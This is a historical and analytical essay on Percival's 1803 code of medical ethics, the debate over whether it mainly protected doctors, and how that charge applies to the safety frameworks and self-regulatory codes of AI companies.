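# Percival's 1803 medical code, the charge that it protected doctors, and the safety codes AI developers write for themselves

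## Percival's 1803 code and the safety codes of AI companies

Thomas Percival (1740–1804), an English physician who practised in Manchester, published an early and influential code of conduct for doctors in 1803. The book, *Medical Ethics*, set out numbered rules on how physicians and surgeons should behave towards patients, towards one another and in court. Medical societies in the United States copied from it for decades. In 1847 the American Medical Association (AMA), a newly founded national body for doctors, adopted a code that kept much of Percival's wording.

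Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now also write rules for themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy on how they test new models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find them, and groups of companies have signed joint promises. Here, a safety code means any document in which AI developers, alone or jointly, state rules for their own conduct on safety. Like Percival's rules, these codes are self-regulation, in which the people or firms bound by the rules also write them and, so far as anyone does, enforce them.

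A guild was an association of people in one trade who controlled entry to it in their town and set the terms on which members sold. The guild charge is that a profession's code mainly protects its members' reputation, income and control of the market. On this view, rules of etiquette among colleagues, as opposed to duties owed to patients or the public, serve to keep mistakes private and competitors out. Veatch (1995), in *Medical Codes and Oaths*, credits the AMA's code with some real ideals of good practice but also calls it an instrument for creating a monopoly. An AI company's safety code easily raises the same suspicion, since the company writes the code and can rewrite it.

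Whether the charge is fair to Percival depends partly on who originally wanted his code, and a fight over hospital posts shows who did.

### The quarrel at the Manchester Infirmary

The Manchester Infirmary, founded in 1752, was a voluntary hospital, a charity for the sick poor. Its subscribers funded it and, as trustees, voted on its rules and elected its doctors. Percival used "the Faculty" as a collective name for the three kinds of medical practitioner. Physicians had university degrees and prescribed for internal disease. Surgeons learned through apprenticeship and hospital work, and they operated and treated wounds and injuries. Apothecaries made and sold medicines, and many families saw their apothecary long before they considered paying for a physician.

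The Infirmary's senior posts were honorary, yet practitioners competed hard for them. A post proved its holder's skill to wealthier patients, and apprentices paid large fees to surgeons who could give them access to the hospital. Pickstone and Butler (1984) worked through the hospital's minutes and the local newspapers for *The Politics of Medicine in Manchester, 1788-1792*, and they report that by 1787 two families, the Whites and the Halls, held four of the six places. The hospital's Rule 13 capped the number of senior staff, which left little room for newcomers such as John Ferriar, an Edinburgh graduate and close associate of Percival's, or William Simmons, a surgeon who arrived in 1789.

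The newcomers had friends among the trustees. Several were political reformers, active against the slave trade and for the civil rights of Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England). In December 1788 this group passed a proposal to drop the cap and elect a fourth physician and a fourth surgeon. The existing staff protested that they had not asked for help and that forcing it on them was an insult. In March 1789 they won a vote to reverse the decision, 114 to 62. The reformers did secure two extra posts for physicians to visit poor patients at home, and Ferriar took one that October.

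Typhus broke out in November 1789, lasted through the winter and worsened again in April. Manchester suffered relatively slightly, but reports from surrounding towns frightened people, and the hospital's shortage of doctors became harder to defend. In the spring Simmons offered to attend poor women in difficult labours on the Infirmary's behalf. The Whites and Halls, who dominated the town's lucrative midwifery practice, argued that such a service belonged in a separate charity, and within weeks they founded one. In June the staff published a letter blaming the hospital's treasurer for the discord, and the trustees responded with a vote of confidence in the treasurer.

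The resignations came in August 1790, while a committee of trustees and doctors was still drafting its plan for a larger staff. A physician named Eason went first. A week later Charles White, the best-known surgeon in the town, resigned with both Halls, complaining of attempts to overturn the Infirmary's constitution. Pickstone and Butler have no doubt that the staff hoped to wreck the expansion by leaving. But ten candidates applied for the surgeons' places alone. On 23 September the trustees voted 217 to 142 to enlarge the staff, and the hospital now had six physicians and six surgeons, including Ferriar and Simmons. The last two of the old physicians resigned some months later.

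We cannot know how much the fever influenced that vote. Pickstone and Butler tried and failed to reconstruct who voted which way, and they allow that some subscribers may simply have wanted posts for their friends. But the recorded arguments include something very close to the guild charge, made two years before Percival began writing his code. The committee wanted a hospital run without regard to "the private views or wishes" of whoever held office. Two manufacturers, the Henshaw brothers, wrote in support that the only opponents would be people who put private interests above public ones.

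In Pickstone and Butler's detailed account, the quarrel was about enlarging the staff. Established practitioners were defending their places against others who wanted in, and a lay board decided between them. Shorter accounts tend to blur this. Veatch describes a dispute among surgeons, physicians and apothecaries, which suggests a conflict between the branches of medicine. Patuzzo, Goracci and Ciliberti (2018), in *Thomas Percival. Discussing the foundation of Medical Ethics*, write that the managers doubled the staff first and that this led to the quarrels, which continued up to the closure of the fever ward in 1791.

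### Who asked for the code

Percival wrote what became the first chapter of his book in the spring of 1792. He had only a loose connection to the Infirmary. He had served as one of its physicians for little more than a year before resigning in 1780, citing a weak constitution and lack of time, and afterwards he advised the hospital without regular duties.

By Percival's account in *Medical Ethics*, the new staff of the Infirmary wanted a code for working together and supplied some of its rules. He wrote in the preface that he composed the chapter "at the request of the physicians and surgeons" of the Infirmary. In a later footnote he added that Ferriar, Simmons and his other colleagues had "desired" him to frame the rules. Ferriar and Simmons, who had both gained their senior posts in the 1790 vote, had suggested the substance of five articles on consultations and operations. Under those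 articles, the most junior doctor present gives an opinion first, a majority decides, and no important operation goes ahead until the physicians and surgeons have consulted and most of them agree to it.

In February 1804, a reviewer in the *Book Reviews* of a medical periodical repeated this account and added his own interpretation that the rules governed the hospital's practice so far as it concerned "the mutual conduct of the medical attendants".

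Later writers often say that the hospital's trustees or managers took the initiative. Pickstone and Butler write that the trustees asked Percival for guidance in 1792 to prevent a repeat of the embarrassing arguments of 1790. The same trustees were insisting that the hospital record its doctors' attendances. Patuzzo and colleagues write that the hospital's managers appointed him. The publisher's note to a 2002 reprint of the book also attributes the request to the trustees, but dates it to 1791.

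If the trustees asked for the first chapter, rather than the staff, it began as a demand from the people who paid for the hospital, not as a professional group's own arrangement for keeping the peace, and the guild charge is weaker for that chapter. Percival's version, that the staff asked, has better evidence. He received the request himself, and he published his account while the colleagues he named were alive to contradict him. Pickstone and Butler know the hospital's minutes well, so their version deserves some weight, but their footnote on the code's origins refers readers to Percival's preface, which says the request came from the doctors.

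The two stories may also both be true. Percival's rules became part of the Infirmary's own rules, which the trustees controlled, so lay governors must at least have accepted them. Most likely, doctors asked for the first chapter, a doctor wrote it and a lay board adopted it. No such board backed the rest of the book. Percival extended the code to the whole profession on his own initiative, out of what he called an earnest desire to promote its "honour and advancement".

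### From "Medical Jurisprudence" to *Medical Ethics*

The larger work took him more than a decade. He had a draft printed privately and sent copies to his correspondents for comment. A historical bibliography's entry for *Medical ethics* (2022) lists two variants of this printing, dated 24 February and 4 April 1794. The editor who reissued Percival's *Medical Ethics* at Oxford in 1849 had seen only one copy, which Percival had given to the Infirmary's library. It stopped at page 96, the end of the fourth chapter, and lacked about twenty paragraphs of the final text. In a handwritten note dated 17 March 1794, Percival said he had long since suspended the project and did not know when he would resume it. His son James, a medical student, had died of a fever the year before. A second son died in 1798, and Percival returned to the book only when a third son took up medicine.

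The 1794 draft was titled *Medical Jurisprudence*. Percival changed the title after some friends objected to the word "jurisprudence", but he defended the word in the preface, pointing out that the Roman emperor Justinian's definition covered moral injunctions as well as enacted law. The old title suits parts of the book rather well, since much of it is written as regulations and one whole chapter is about the law.

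Percival also dropped two planned sections, one on the "Powers, Privileges, Honours, and Emoluments of the Faculty" (the standing and pay of doctors) and the other on doctors' moral, religious and political character. In 1803 he explained that covering powers and pay would have led him too far afield, and that he preferred to keep to what belonged strictly to medical ethics. That section would have strongly supported the charge that the code protected doctors. Its omission does not refute the charge, because the second chapter kept rules on fees and on relations between competing doctors.

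The published code has four chapters and 92 numbered articles:

- Chapter I, on hospitals and other medical charities, grew out of the Infirmary rules. Besides consultations and operations it covers the wards themselves: doctors should question patients in a voice that others cannot overhear, should not stint on expensive drugs in dangerous cases, and should try new remedies only after consulting colleagues. Percival also sketched a hospital register with tables of patients' diseases, outcomes, ages and occupations, so that physicians could compare results.
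- Chapter II, the longest by number of articles, deals with private practice. Here doctors compete for paying patients, and the articles take up fees, seniority, consultations, and what a physician may do when another physician's patient calls.
- Chapter III is a short set of rules for physicians dealing with apothecaries.
- Chapter IV covers duties that require a knowledge of law, among them evidence about wills, insanity, homicide, poisoning and rape, and the conduct of a surgeon whom a duellist asks to attend.

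Percival added long explanatory notes and a sermon on hospital duties by his late son Thomas. He dedicated the book to Sir George Baker, a royal physician and former president of the College of Physicians in London, who had commented on the text.

### The line to the AMA code of 1847

American doctors quickly took up parts of the book. In 1808 an association of Boston physicians adopted a code, known as the "Boston Medical Police", with nine sections on matters such as consultations, fees, interference with another doctor's practice and quack medicines. All of its precepts appear in Percival's second chapter, according to the encyclopedia article *Medical Ethics, History of the Americas*. Over the next 34 years, at least thirteen medical societies in eleven states modelled their codes on Boston's. New York's state society returned to Percival's wider scope in 1823. In 1832 a Baltimore society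 added a section on what patients owe their doctors, an idea that the Philadelphia physician Benjamin Rush had set out in a lecture.

Isaac Hays presented the AMA's code to the convention in Philadelphia in May 1847. He said that the drafting committee had examined a great number of American codes and found that all of them were based on Percival's. The committee therefore kept Percival's words wherever they suited its purpose. Hays also credited a few sections to "the late Dr. Rush". Rush had died in 1813, though some later accounts, including that of Patuzzo and colleagues, place him on the committee.

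The three chapters of the American Medical Association (AMA) code set out paired obligations between physicians and patients, among physicians, and between the profession and the public. This pairing departs from Percival's plan. It gives patients duties too, so they must obey prescriptions promptly and should give their reasons if they dismiss a doctor. An English editor who reprinted the code in 1849 added notes matching its articles to Percival's. The opening article reproduces the first article of Percival's hospital chapter almost word for word, but most of the other matches are with his chapter on private practice. Veatch likewise finds no hospital etiquette in the AMA code and barely a mention of courts or pharmacists.

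The AMA's code largely dropped the part of Percival's work that a lay board had adopted for its own hospital and kept the part about doctors competing with one another. The charge of protecting doctors is therefore stronger against the AMA's code than against Percival's 1803 book.

From 1855 the AMA required any state or local society to adopt the code if it wanted to send delegates to AMA meetings. The Canadian Medical Association adopted a nearly identical code in 1868, and the AMA did not revise its own until 1903.

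### The documents that AI developers write

Percival's code was a single book, but AI developers' rules are spread across several kinds of document. The charge that a code protects the group that wrote it does not apply to all of these documents in the same way.

The most detailed kind of safety code is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the moment. Anthropic released its first framework in September 2023. Version 3.4, the current text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026. It covers risk reports, outside review of those reports and the company's internal governance, and includes recommendations for the whole industry.

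OpenAI's equivalent, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is older. Version 2, dated 15 April 2025, concentrates on three areas of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. OpenAI still uses the framework. In August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the framework's top level, in a forthcoming model called Astra. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

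Safety frameworks are no longer purely voluntary. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices line up with new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for both its legal compliance and internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. Readers now have to compare the two documents to tell which of OpenAI's commitments are voluntary.

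A founding charter is much shorter and more general. OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a small non-profit laboratory. It sets out principles for developing artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It has no test procedures or version numbers. It does include a promise few businesses would make, which is to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close to the goal first and start assisting it.

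Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also jointly signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, promising to publish frameworks of the kind just described. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit and announced the signatures, so it is unclear, as it was in Manchester, whether the practitioners or the people overseeing them asked for the rules.

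In computing, the codes that most closely resemble Percival's are those for individual practitioners. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a membership society for computing professionals, last revised its Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct in 2018. The code addresses individual engineers and researchers, as Percival's addressed individual physicians. But nobody needs to join the ACM to build an AI model, and the code does not bind the companies that employ ACM members.

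The new constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does not belong on this list, although its name suggests that it should. Its rules are mainly for the model's behaviour. It describes how Claude should act and why, including what Claude should put first when its aims conflict, and Anthropic uses it in training. Claude would depart from the constitution by deceiving a user, for example. If Anthropic failed to publish a risk report that it had promised, the company would break its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, even if Claude had followed the constitution perfectly.

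## The charge that Percival's code served doctors, and the defence

Chauncey Leake, an American pharmacologist who edited Percival's book in 1927, called the term "medical ethics" in its title a misnomer, because most of Percival's rules concern how doctors deal with other doctors. Leake considered this medical etiquette, which he defined as the courtesy that physicians owe one another. He thought medical ethics should deal with the ultimate consequences of what physicians do to their patients and to society. He allowed that the circumstances in Manchester had obliged Percival to dwell on etiquette. Waddington, in *The Development of Medical Ethics* (1975), adopted Leake's distinction and used it to make a harsher argument.

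Ivan Waddington, a sociologist at the University of Leicester, was arguing mainly with other sociologists, who since the 1930s had explained professional codes by the client's ignorance. On their theory, a patient cannot tell a good doctor from a bad one, or an honest one from a cheat, so the good and honest doctors vouch for one another. If so, Percival's code, the founding text of modern medical ethics, ought to be largely about patients. Waddington set aside the fourth chapter, on the law, and found that only about six of the remaining 48 pages took up ethical problems between doctor and patient. The advice on those pages was vague (a doctor should treat every case with attention, steadiness and humanity), whereas for consultations Percival set the order in which everyone speaks and a method for working out who is senior.

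Waddington's own explanation was that codes came mostly from the need to contain rivalry between practitioners. The law still recognised physicians, surgeons and apothecaries as separate orders, but more and more practitioners did the work of all three. By the 1830s these general practitioners probably supplied nine-tenths of the qualified medical care in England. Hospital consultants also acted as family doctors to a few rich households, so a general practitioner who called one in for a second opinion was introducing a good patient to a competitor. Waddington found the resulting disputes throughout the medical press. In 1837 doctors in Newport and Monmouth were distributing handbills that attacked one another. Of 27 "queries in medical ethics" that a London journal printed with answers in 1849, 14 were about consultations or about taking over another doctor's case.

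Nearly all of that evidence dates from the 1830s or later. It explains well why doctors of the 1840s wanted rules, but it is weaker evidence of what Percival was doing in 1792. Waddington also describes the Manchester quarrel as purely internal to the profession, which is hard to reconcile with the lay trustees' part in it. But he claimed only that earlier writers had greatly overstated patients' part in the development of medical ethics, not that patients were irrelevant to it.

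Jeffrey Berlant, another sociologist, made the economic charge in a 1975 book and a 1978 article. He argued that official medical codes tend towards monopoly, and he found monopolistic rules in Percival's code on trust inducement, consultations, criticism and fees. Trust inducement is Berlant's term for using a code to make the public trust a profession without checking it.

Several of Percival's rules fit the charge. He told doctors to avoid general charges of selfishness against the profession and jokes that cast doubt on whether medicine works. In private consultations, he based seniority on years of practice in the town, partly to protect the local order of precedence from "new settlers". This worry is odd, because his allies Ferriar and Simmons had been new settlers themselves. Under other articles, doctors were to keep accusations against colleagues inside the profession, and those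 in each town were to adopt a common rule on fees. The plainest example is in the chapter on apothecaries, where Percival wanted to discourage people from sending prescriptions to a druggist "for the sake of a small saving in expense", because apothecaries lost business by it.

Berlant thought that the AMA's codes, from 1847 onwards, contained even more rules of this kind. To show that things could have gone differently, he pointed to John Gregory, a professor of medicine at Edinburgh who published lectures on the duties of a physician in the early 1770s. Berlant found attitudes hostile to monopoly in these lectures. Patuzzo and colleagues admire Gregory for similar reasons. In their account, he centred his ethics on the relationship between doctor and patient, drew on the moral philosophy of David Hume, and wanted society to be free to decide about its own health even if doctors lost their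 privileges as a result. The profession's official bodies had access to Gregory's lectures but based their codes on Percival's work.

The contrast between Percival and Gregory is probably too sharp. Percival called Gregory's lectures "excellent" in his preface and hoped that his own book would illustrate them rather than interfere with them. Laurence McCullough, in *Thomas Percival’s Medical Ethics and the Invention of Medical Professionalism* (2022), argues that Percival joined Gregory's revolt against a long tradition of medicine as a business. Medical societies may also have preferred Percival for the practical reason that his book contained rules they could copy, such as who speaks first in a consultation or who collects the fee when a doctor is ill. Gregory was lecturing to students about how a good physician thinks and behaves.

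Patuzzo and colleagues make the same charge against current codes. Medical associations consist almost entirely of doctors and still write their own codes, and Patuzzo and colleagues argue that the result is a kind of internal contract that defends the profession's position. They see an obvious conflict of interest and want patients' representatives and moral philosophers to help write the codes. As long as bodies that represent the profession write them, they expect codes of medical ethics to be mislabelled codes of etiquette. Most AI companies' safety frameworks would fail that standard regardless of their content, because the companies write them themselves. Authorship is a fair reason for suspicion, but Patuzzo and colleagues do not test it against the articles of any current code. A committee of doctors can write a rule that costs doctors money, and adding patients to the committee does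 not guarantee that their views will prevail.

### Baker's contract

Robert Baker, a philosopher at Union College, answered Waddington directly in a 1993 essay, "Deciphering Percival's Code". The historian Andreas-Holger Maehle summarised it in a book review in *Medical History* the following year. Baker read the code as a social contract between a profession and the public. He traced the idea to the clergyman Thomas Gisborne, who held that anyone who enjoys the privileges of an "office", meaning a station in society such as that of magistrate, lawyer or physician, has tacitly agreed to carry out its duties with care. On this reading, Percival's code set out the duties that doctors owe the public in return for their standing.

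Percival does use the phrase "tacit compact", but for an agreement among the members of a profession, to which the public is not a party. In his article on esprit de corps, a man enters into this compact with his fellow members when he joins the profession. It commits him to obey the group's laws and promote its honour and interest, so far as these are consistent with morality and "the general good of mankind".

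The legal chapter, which Waddington had left out, opens with better evidence for Baker. Parliament had excused doctors from juries, parish offices and other civic burdens. Percival told them to treat these exemptions as an incentive to work diligently, since Parliament had assumed that important work filled their time. This is very close to Gisborne's idea of an office, though it is less clear who had the idea first. Percival says in his preface that he sent Gisborne a considerable part of the draft while Gisborne was still writing his own book, so the two may have borrowed from each other.

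Baker gave a shorter version of his case in *Writing a Code of Ethics* (1999), a newsletter issue that the philosopher Michael Davis edited. Before Percival, Baker writes, professional men relied on personal honour. A doctor swore an oath in the first person, to ideals so general that he had to interpret them for himself. Damage to his reputation could ruin him, so he answered attacks with lawsuits, hostile pamphlets and occasionally a duel. Personal honour may have kept up standards among doctors who worked alone, but it worked badly in hospitals, where many doctors had to cooperate. Percival replaced the oath with numbered duties that were the same for everyone, and justified them by the profession's shared responsibility for the sick.

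Baker's account of the Manchester dispute suits this argument. He says that a dispute among surgeons led to a work stoppage in 1792, during an epidemic, and that the hospital turned desperate patients away. The resignations actually came in 1790, and although wounded honour played a part, the old staff were also defending their positions.

Baker and Waddington both believe that Percival's rules were a way to stop doctors from fighting. Waddington treats the rules as the profession solving its own problem. Baker replies, in effect, that hospital patients share the problem, because they suffer when their doctors cannot work together. He extended the argument to the American codes in a second volume of essays. According to a later notice in the same journal's *Book Reviews*, he saw their emphasis on consultations as a response to a real "cooperative dilemma" rather than a fondness for old manners.

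Baker also emphasises the articles that set doctors against the people who ran hospitals. Percival argued that cheap drugs were a false saving, since patients needed larger doses for longer, and that even a real saving was unacceptable if it killed people. The senior doctors held honorary posts and had no obvious way to profit from better drugs. Baker argues that this gave them a moral mandate to judge their own trustees. A few articles later, Percival proposed a monthly committee of doctors to look into matters such as overcrowding, diet and cleanliness, and he expected its united votes to have "full influence over the governors of the charity". The committee's work would have helped patients, for example through cleaner wards, but it would also have given doctors a good deal of control over the hospital.

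### Other defences

Some defenders, including the American physician and philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, find a moral philosophy behind Percival's rules. Patuzzo and colleagues, who are not persuaded by such readings, describe this philosophy as a theory of virtue that Percival chose after years of study. Pickstone, in an essay that Maehle reviewed alongside Baker's, placed Percival in the tradition of Bishop Joseph Butler and thought he was defending an ideal of civic and medical virtue already under threat by 1803. Haakonssen, in *Medicine and Morals in the Enlightenment* (1997), sees Gregory, Percival and Benjamin Rush as adapting traditional moral ideas to a changing medical world, above all to the voluntary hospital.

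These readings make it hard to dismiss the whole book as manners. Percival plainly held a serious theory of virtue, but he also wanted his profession to be well paid. In his article on fees he wrote that wealth, rank and independence are the "primary" ends a young physician has in view, and he called them wise and laudable. He described knowledge, benevolence and active virtue as the means of getting them, but he ranked the means above the ends, which makes the passage somewhat less self-serving. The 1807 edition, which his son published after his death, omits the word "primary".

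Maehle (2021), in *A Short History of British Medical Ethics*, argues from the disciplinary cases of the General Medical Council, which has kept Britain's register of doctors since 1858, that the interests of patients and doctors often coincided. A doctor who abuses a patient's trust, for instance, harms both the patient and the profession's reputation, so striking him off the register serves both. This usefully corrects the assumption that whatever helps doctors must hurt patients. It does not help much with Percival, since the cases begin more than fifty years after his book, and it leaves open what happens when the two interests diverge. Maehle also cites research on doctors in the British Medical Association who described professional and public interests as interlinked, but this is weak evidence because they would have said so whether or not it was true.

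Berlant and Waddington were writing when theologians, philosophers and lawyers were beginning to take medical ethics out of doctors' hands. The historian Roger Cooter, cited by Maehle, thinks this encouraged them to look for selfishness in the older codes. Waddington comes close to admitting this when he ends by quoting a description of sociology as "the art of mistrust" and recommending rather less trust in what professionals say about their own codes.

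Leake, however, had called the title a misnomer in 1927, long before any of this. The defence also reflects its time: Baker, writing in 1999, compared the trustees of eighteenth-century hospitals to the managed care organisations of his own day. We have to check both readings against Percival's text, because knowing what prompted them doesn't tell us whether they are right.

### What a page count can show

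Waddington's count seems about right, but it is hard to know what follows from it. The sociologist Andrew Abbott compared codes across professions and found that an emphasis on obligations to colleagues is one of their basic properties. If so, a large share of such rules does not show that Percival was unusually selfish. Abbott also found that rival theories of the professions, including the theory that they seek monopoly, can each explain this emphasis, so the count is not evidence for one theory over another.

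We can also learn little from Waddington's figure about the pages that are not about patients. In the 1849 reprint, nearly ten of the fifty or so pages in the first three chapters deal with hospital registers, overcrowded wards, dispensaries for the poor, and institutions for venereal disease and insanity. These subjects are neither bedside ethics nor courtesy between doctors. The legal chapter, which Waddington excluded, is about as long as the other three together, and much of it concerns what doctors owe to courts and the public.

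More importantly, a rule about colleagues may exist to protect the patient. The twelfth article of the hospital chapter deals with new treatments. Percival wanted doctors to devise them when the usual methods had failed or when a case had features that nobody had seen before, and he thought the poor would benefit most because there were more of them. But sound reason, close analogy or well-attested facts had to support the attempt, and no trial was to begin "without a previous consultation of the Physicians or Surgeons". Percival did not let hospital patients choose their doctor, and a poor patient was badly placed to refuse one. The consultation protected that patient by having other trained people consider the treatment before a doctor tried it.

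The twelfth article belongs under both etiquette and ethics. It is etiquette if we sort rules by who is talking to whom, but ethics if we sort them by their consequences for patients, which Leake himself made part of his definition of ethics. This is a problem for Waddington's method, which depends on putting each page under one heading.

The protection was still limited. Percival did not require the patient's agreement to the trial. In another article he told doctors who examined a patient before a consultation to conceal the danger carefully. Only the colleagues of the man proposing an experiment had the job of stopping it, and three articles earlier Percival had made those colleagues guardians of one another's honour.

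Other rules about colleagues are just as mixed. The speaking order in consultations, which Waddington connects with rank, stops the most junior doctor from just agreeing with his seniors. That could well help the patient, but Percival gives no reason for the rule, so this purpose is a guess. He justifies the rule on seniority in private practice as a way to prevent disputes among doctors and disruption by newcomers, and does not mention patients. Yet in the next article he opens private consultations to able practitioners without a university education, on the ground that "the good of the patient is the sole object in view". This rule works against the graduates' monopoly.

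The short chapter on apothecaries is the best illustration. Percival told physicians to inspect an apothecary's drugs from time to time, however honest the apothecary seemed. If a family asked an apothecary to recommend a physician, the apothecary was to disregard his own friends and connections and name the person most likely to cure the patient. The article against sending prescriptions to a cheaper druggist appears between those two, and a page count puts all three in the same category.

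### Motive, effect and function

Much of this dispute mixes three claims that need different evidence. The first, about motive, is that Percival wrote the rules to benefit doctors. The second, about effect, is that the rules left patients worse off, or doctors richer, than they would otherwise have been. The third, about function, is that the profession kept and copied the rules because they were useful to it, whatever Percival intended.

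There is little evidence of Percival's motives. Both sides can quote his wish to promote the profession's honour and advancement. In the letter to his son Edward at the front of the book, he said he had framed every moral rule with another son in mind, the medical student who died, hoping it would guide that son's conduct. It sounds as if he wanted his son to be a good doctor, and perhaps a respected one. Baker says we do not know why Percival went on to publish the general code in 1794, because most of his personal papers burned in the bombing of Manchester in the Second World War.

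The motive behind a code may matter less than either side supposes. An AI company that published a safety framework purely to reassure investors could still hold back a dangerous model by following it, and a well-intentioned company could write a framework too loose to hold back any model.

Patients would care about the effects of Percival's text, but hardly anyone in the argument over it measures them. Waddington, Baker, and Patuzzo and colleagues work mostly from its wording. Evidence of an effect might include what doctors charged in a town before and after they adopted a common rule on fees, or how often consultations at the Infirmary stopped an operation. Davis also doubts that Percival wrote a professional code at all, because a code needs authority behind it and Percival had none over his profession. The hospital rules became a code once the Infirmary adopted them, but the rest of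 the book was closer to a textbook, and in Davis's view there was no real code of medical ethics before the Boston one of 1808. If that is right, critics who want to show that the rules kept fees up or rivals out have to look at the societies that adopted them, because a textbook that binds nobody is unlikely to have done much of either.

Waddington's argument is about the code's function, so evidence that Percival was sincere does not answer it. Percival could have meant what he wrote about tenderness and humanity, while later doctors valued his book for its rules on poaching patients. The medical press of the 1840s gives this claim decent support, because doctors there asked for rules and explained why they wanted them. In 1849, W. B. Kesteven blamed the profession's "jealousies, bickerings, and calumnies" on the lack of an agreed ethical principle.

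But a rule can have several functions at once. Mark Frankel holds that all professional codes serve multiple interests. The consultation before a new treatment could restrain a reckless doctor, and it would also spread the blame if the patient died. A hospital might keep the rule for either reason, and the patient would get some protection in both cases. So critics who show that a rule was useful to doctors have not yet shown that it was useless or harmful to anyone else. Baker's contract, in turn, explains how Percival justified doctors' privileges but does not establish whether the public got what it was supposedly promised.

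### "Public trusts"

Rules that require doctors to give something up are better evidence for the defence than rules that benefit everyone. The strongest example is the last article of the chapter on private practice, where Percival considers when an ageing doctor should stop practising.

Percival asked doctors to examine their own faculties from time to time as they grew older. An ageing doctor may remember only faintly the comparisons on which he bases his treatment, and become unsure of his own measures. His senses may dull, making it harder to read symptoms or predict what will happen. Once he notices these changes he must retire at once, whatever fame or fortune he loses, and even if nobody else has noticed. Percival thought the duty still more pressing for surgeons, because eyesight, touch and a steady hand often fail before the understanding does. He called both professions "public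 trusts, properly rendered lucrative whilst they fulfil them", which their members are bound to give up when they can no longer do the work.

It is difficult to read this as etiquette. A doctor whose decline is not yet visible still has patients who trust him and an income to lose, and a rule written for his benefit would let him carry on. Percival also held that doctors may properly earn well only while they fulfil the trust. This is much closer to Baker's contract than the article on the "tacit compact" is. A sceptic could reply, correctly, that younger colleagues would inherit the retiring doctor's patients, and that old surgeons who blunder give the whole profession a bad name. But Percival's rule applies before the public has any blunder to see.

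The weak point is enforcement. Percival left the decision to retire to "the moral discretion of the individual". He made hospital doctors consult one another about operations and new remedies, but he gave nobody the job of examining a surgeon whose hand had begun to shake. Baker credits him with replacing private honour with common rules, but on retirement Percival went back to honour and left each doctor to decide whether his own judgement was failing.

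## How a company's safety code differs from a profession's code

Waddington and Berlant made the guild charge against doctors who competed for the same patients and agreed on rules for doing so. An AI company usually writes its own frontier safety framework. The parts of the charge that require an agreement among rivals do not apply to a single company, but the parts that require only an author with a reputation or an income to protect can still apply.

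### Agreements between rivals

A medical society's code bound doctors who would otherwise have competed more freely. Percival's common rule on fees, for example, could work only if nearly every doctor in the town kept to it. Such a rule is a restraint of competition, meaning a rule or agreement that limits how sellers compete on price, output, advertising or entry.

A safety code written by one company does not bind its rivals. In September 2026 Microsoft opened a consultation on a draft code of conduct that would constrain how it trains and deploys its models, as Daws reported in *Microsoft AI opens review on Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026). Percival similarly consulted correspondents on his 1794 draft, and both he and Microsoft kept the final say. But Google and OpenAI do not have to follow Microsoft's code, and if the rules slow Microsoft down, its rivals can take its customers. Strümke,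 Slavkovik and Madai (2021) write in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* that a company that takes on ethical development alone may fall behind, although they allow that ethical products sometimes sell better. The charge of restraining competition therefore mostly fails against a single company's code, but it could hold if legislators turned a large company's code into law and smaller companies could not afford to comply.

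Companies also have a reason to write codes together, because acting alone puts a company at a disadvantage. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, each company is to set up internal controls, bring in an independent auditor to assess them, and form a board committee to evaluate the auditor's reports. The accord brings rivals together, which a restraint of competition requires, but it does not fix prices or limit how fast anyone builds, so they can compete as hard as before. A joint promise to slow down would limit that competition.

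The charge of protecting reputations applies to both kinds of code. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that developers lose nothing by signing a self-regulatory code without clear and enforceable obligations, and can immediately look more trustworthy. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites similar warnings that a company can publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability. But doctors share a reputation in a way that companies do not. A scandal about one surgeon embarrasses the others in the town, so they have a reason to keep quiet about it. OpenAI might even gain customers from an accident at Anthropic, unless the accident was bad enough to lead to new laws for both. We should therefore expect a company's code to be lenient about the company's own mistakes, but not especially lenient about its rivals'.

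### Patients, users and strangers

A doctor's first duty is to the patient. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) treats the physician as a standard example of a fiduciary, someone who has expertise or power over another person and must act in that person's best interests. Courts can impose large financial penalties on a fiduciary who breaks this duty.

Mittelstadt found that commercial AI development has no equivalent of the patient, whose interests come first in medicine. Companies and their employees, he wrote, owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. He acknowledged that hospitals also have budgets to meet and that private firms develop many new treatments, but he thought the similarity superficial because strict regulation stops medical institutions from sacrificing patients to profit.

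In a reply published in August 2026, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Lange (2026) argues that companies running AI assistants do owe their users fiduciary duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Users cannot inspect how the company trains or revises the assistant, and over months they come to rely on it. Lange accepts that power over someone's welfare is not enough to create these duties, since employers have it over employees without being their fiduciaries. The company must also have undertaken to act for the user, and Lange argues that it in effect does so by designing an assistant to seem attentive and concerned for the user. Fiduciary law typically holds people to such undertakings even when their contracts disclaim them. On this account, a company already owes these duties if its general-purpose assistant knows a good deal about a user after months of use.

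Lange and Mittelstadt could both be right, because Mittelstadt described the duties that existing institutions recognised in 2019, while Lange argues about what companies owe. Lange also points out that a doctor cannot set and revise the terms of the relationship with a patient alone. A developer sets the terms by designing the system, and can later change both. The suspicion that a code will favour its author is, if anything, stronger for a company with that much control than it was for Percival.

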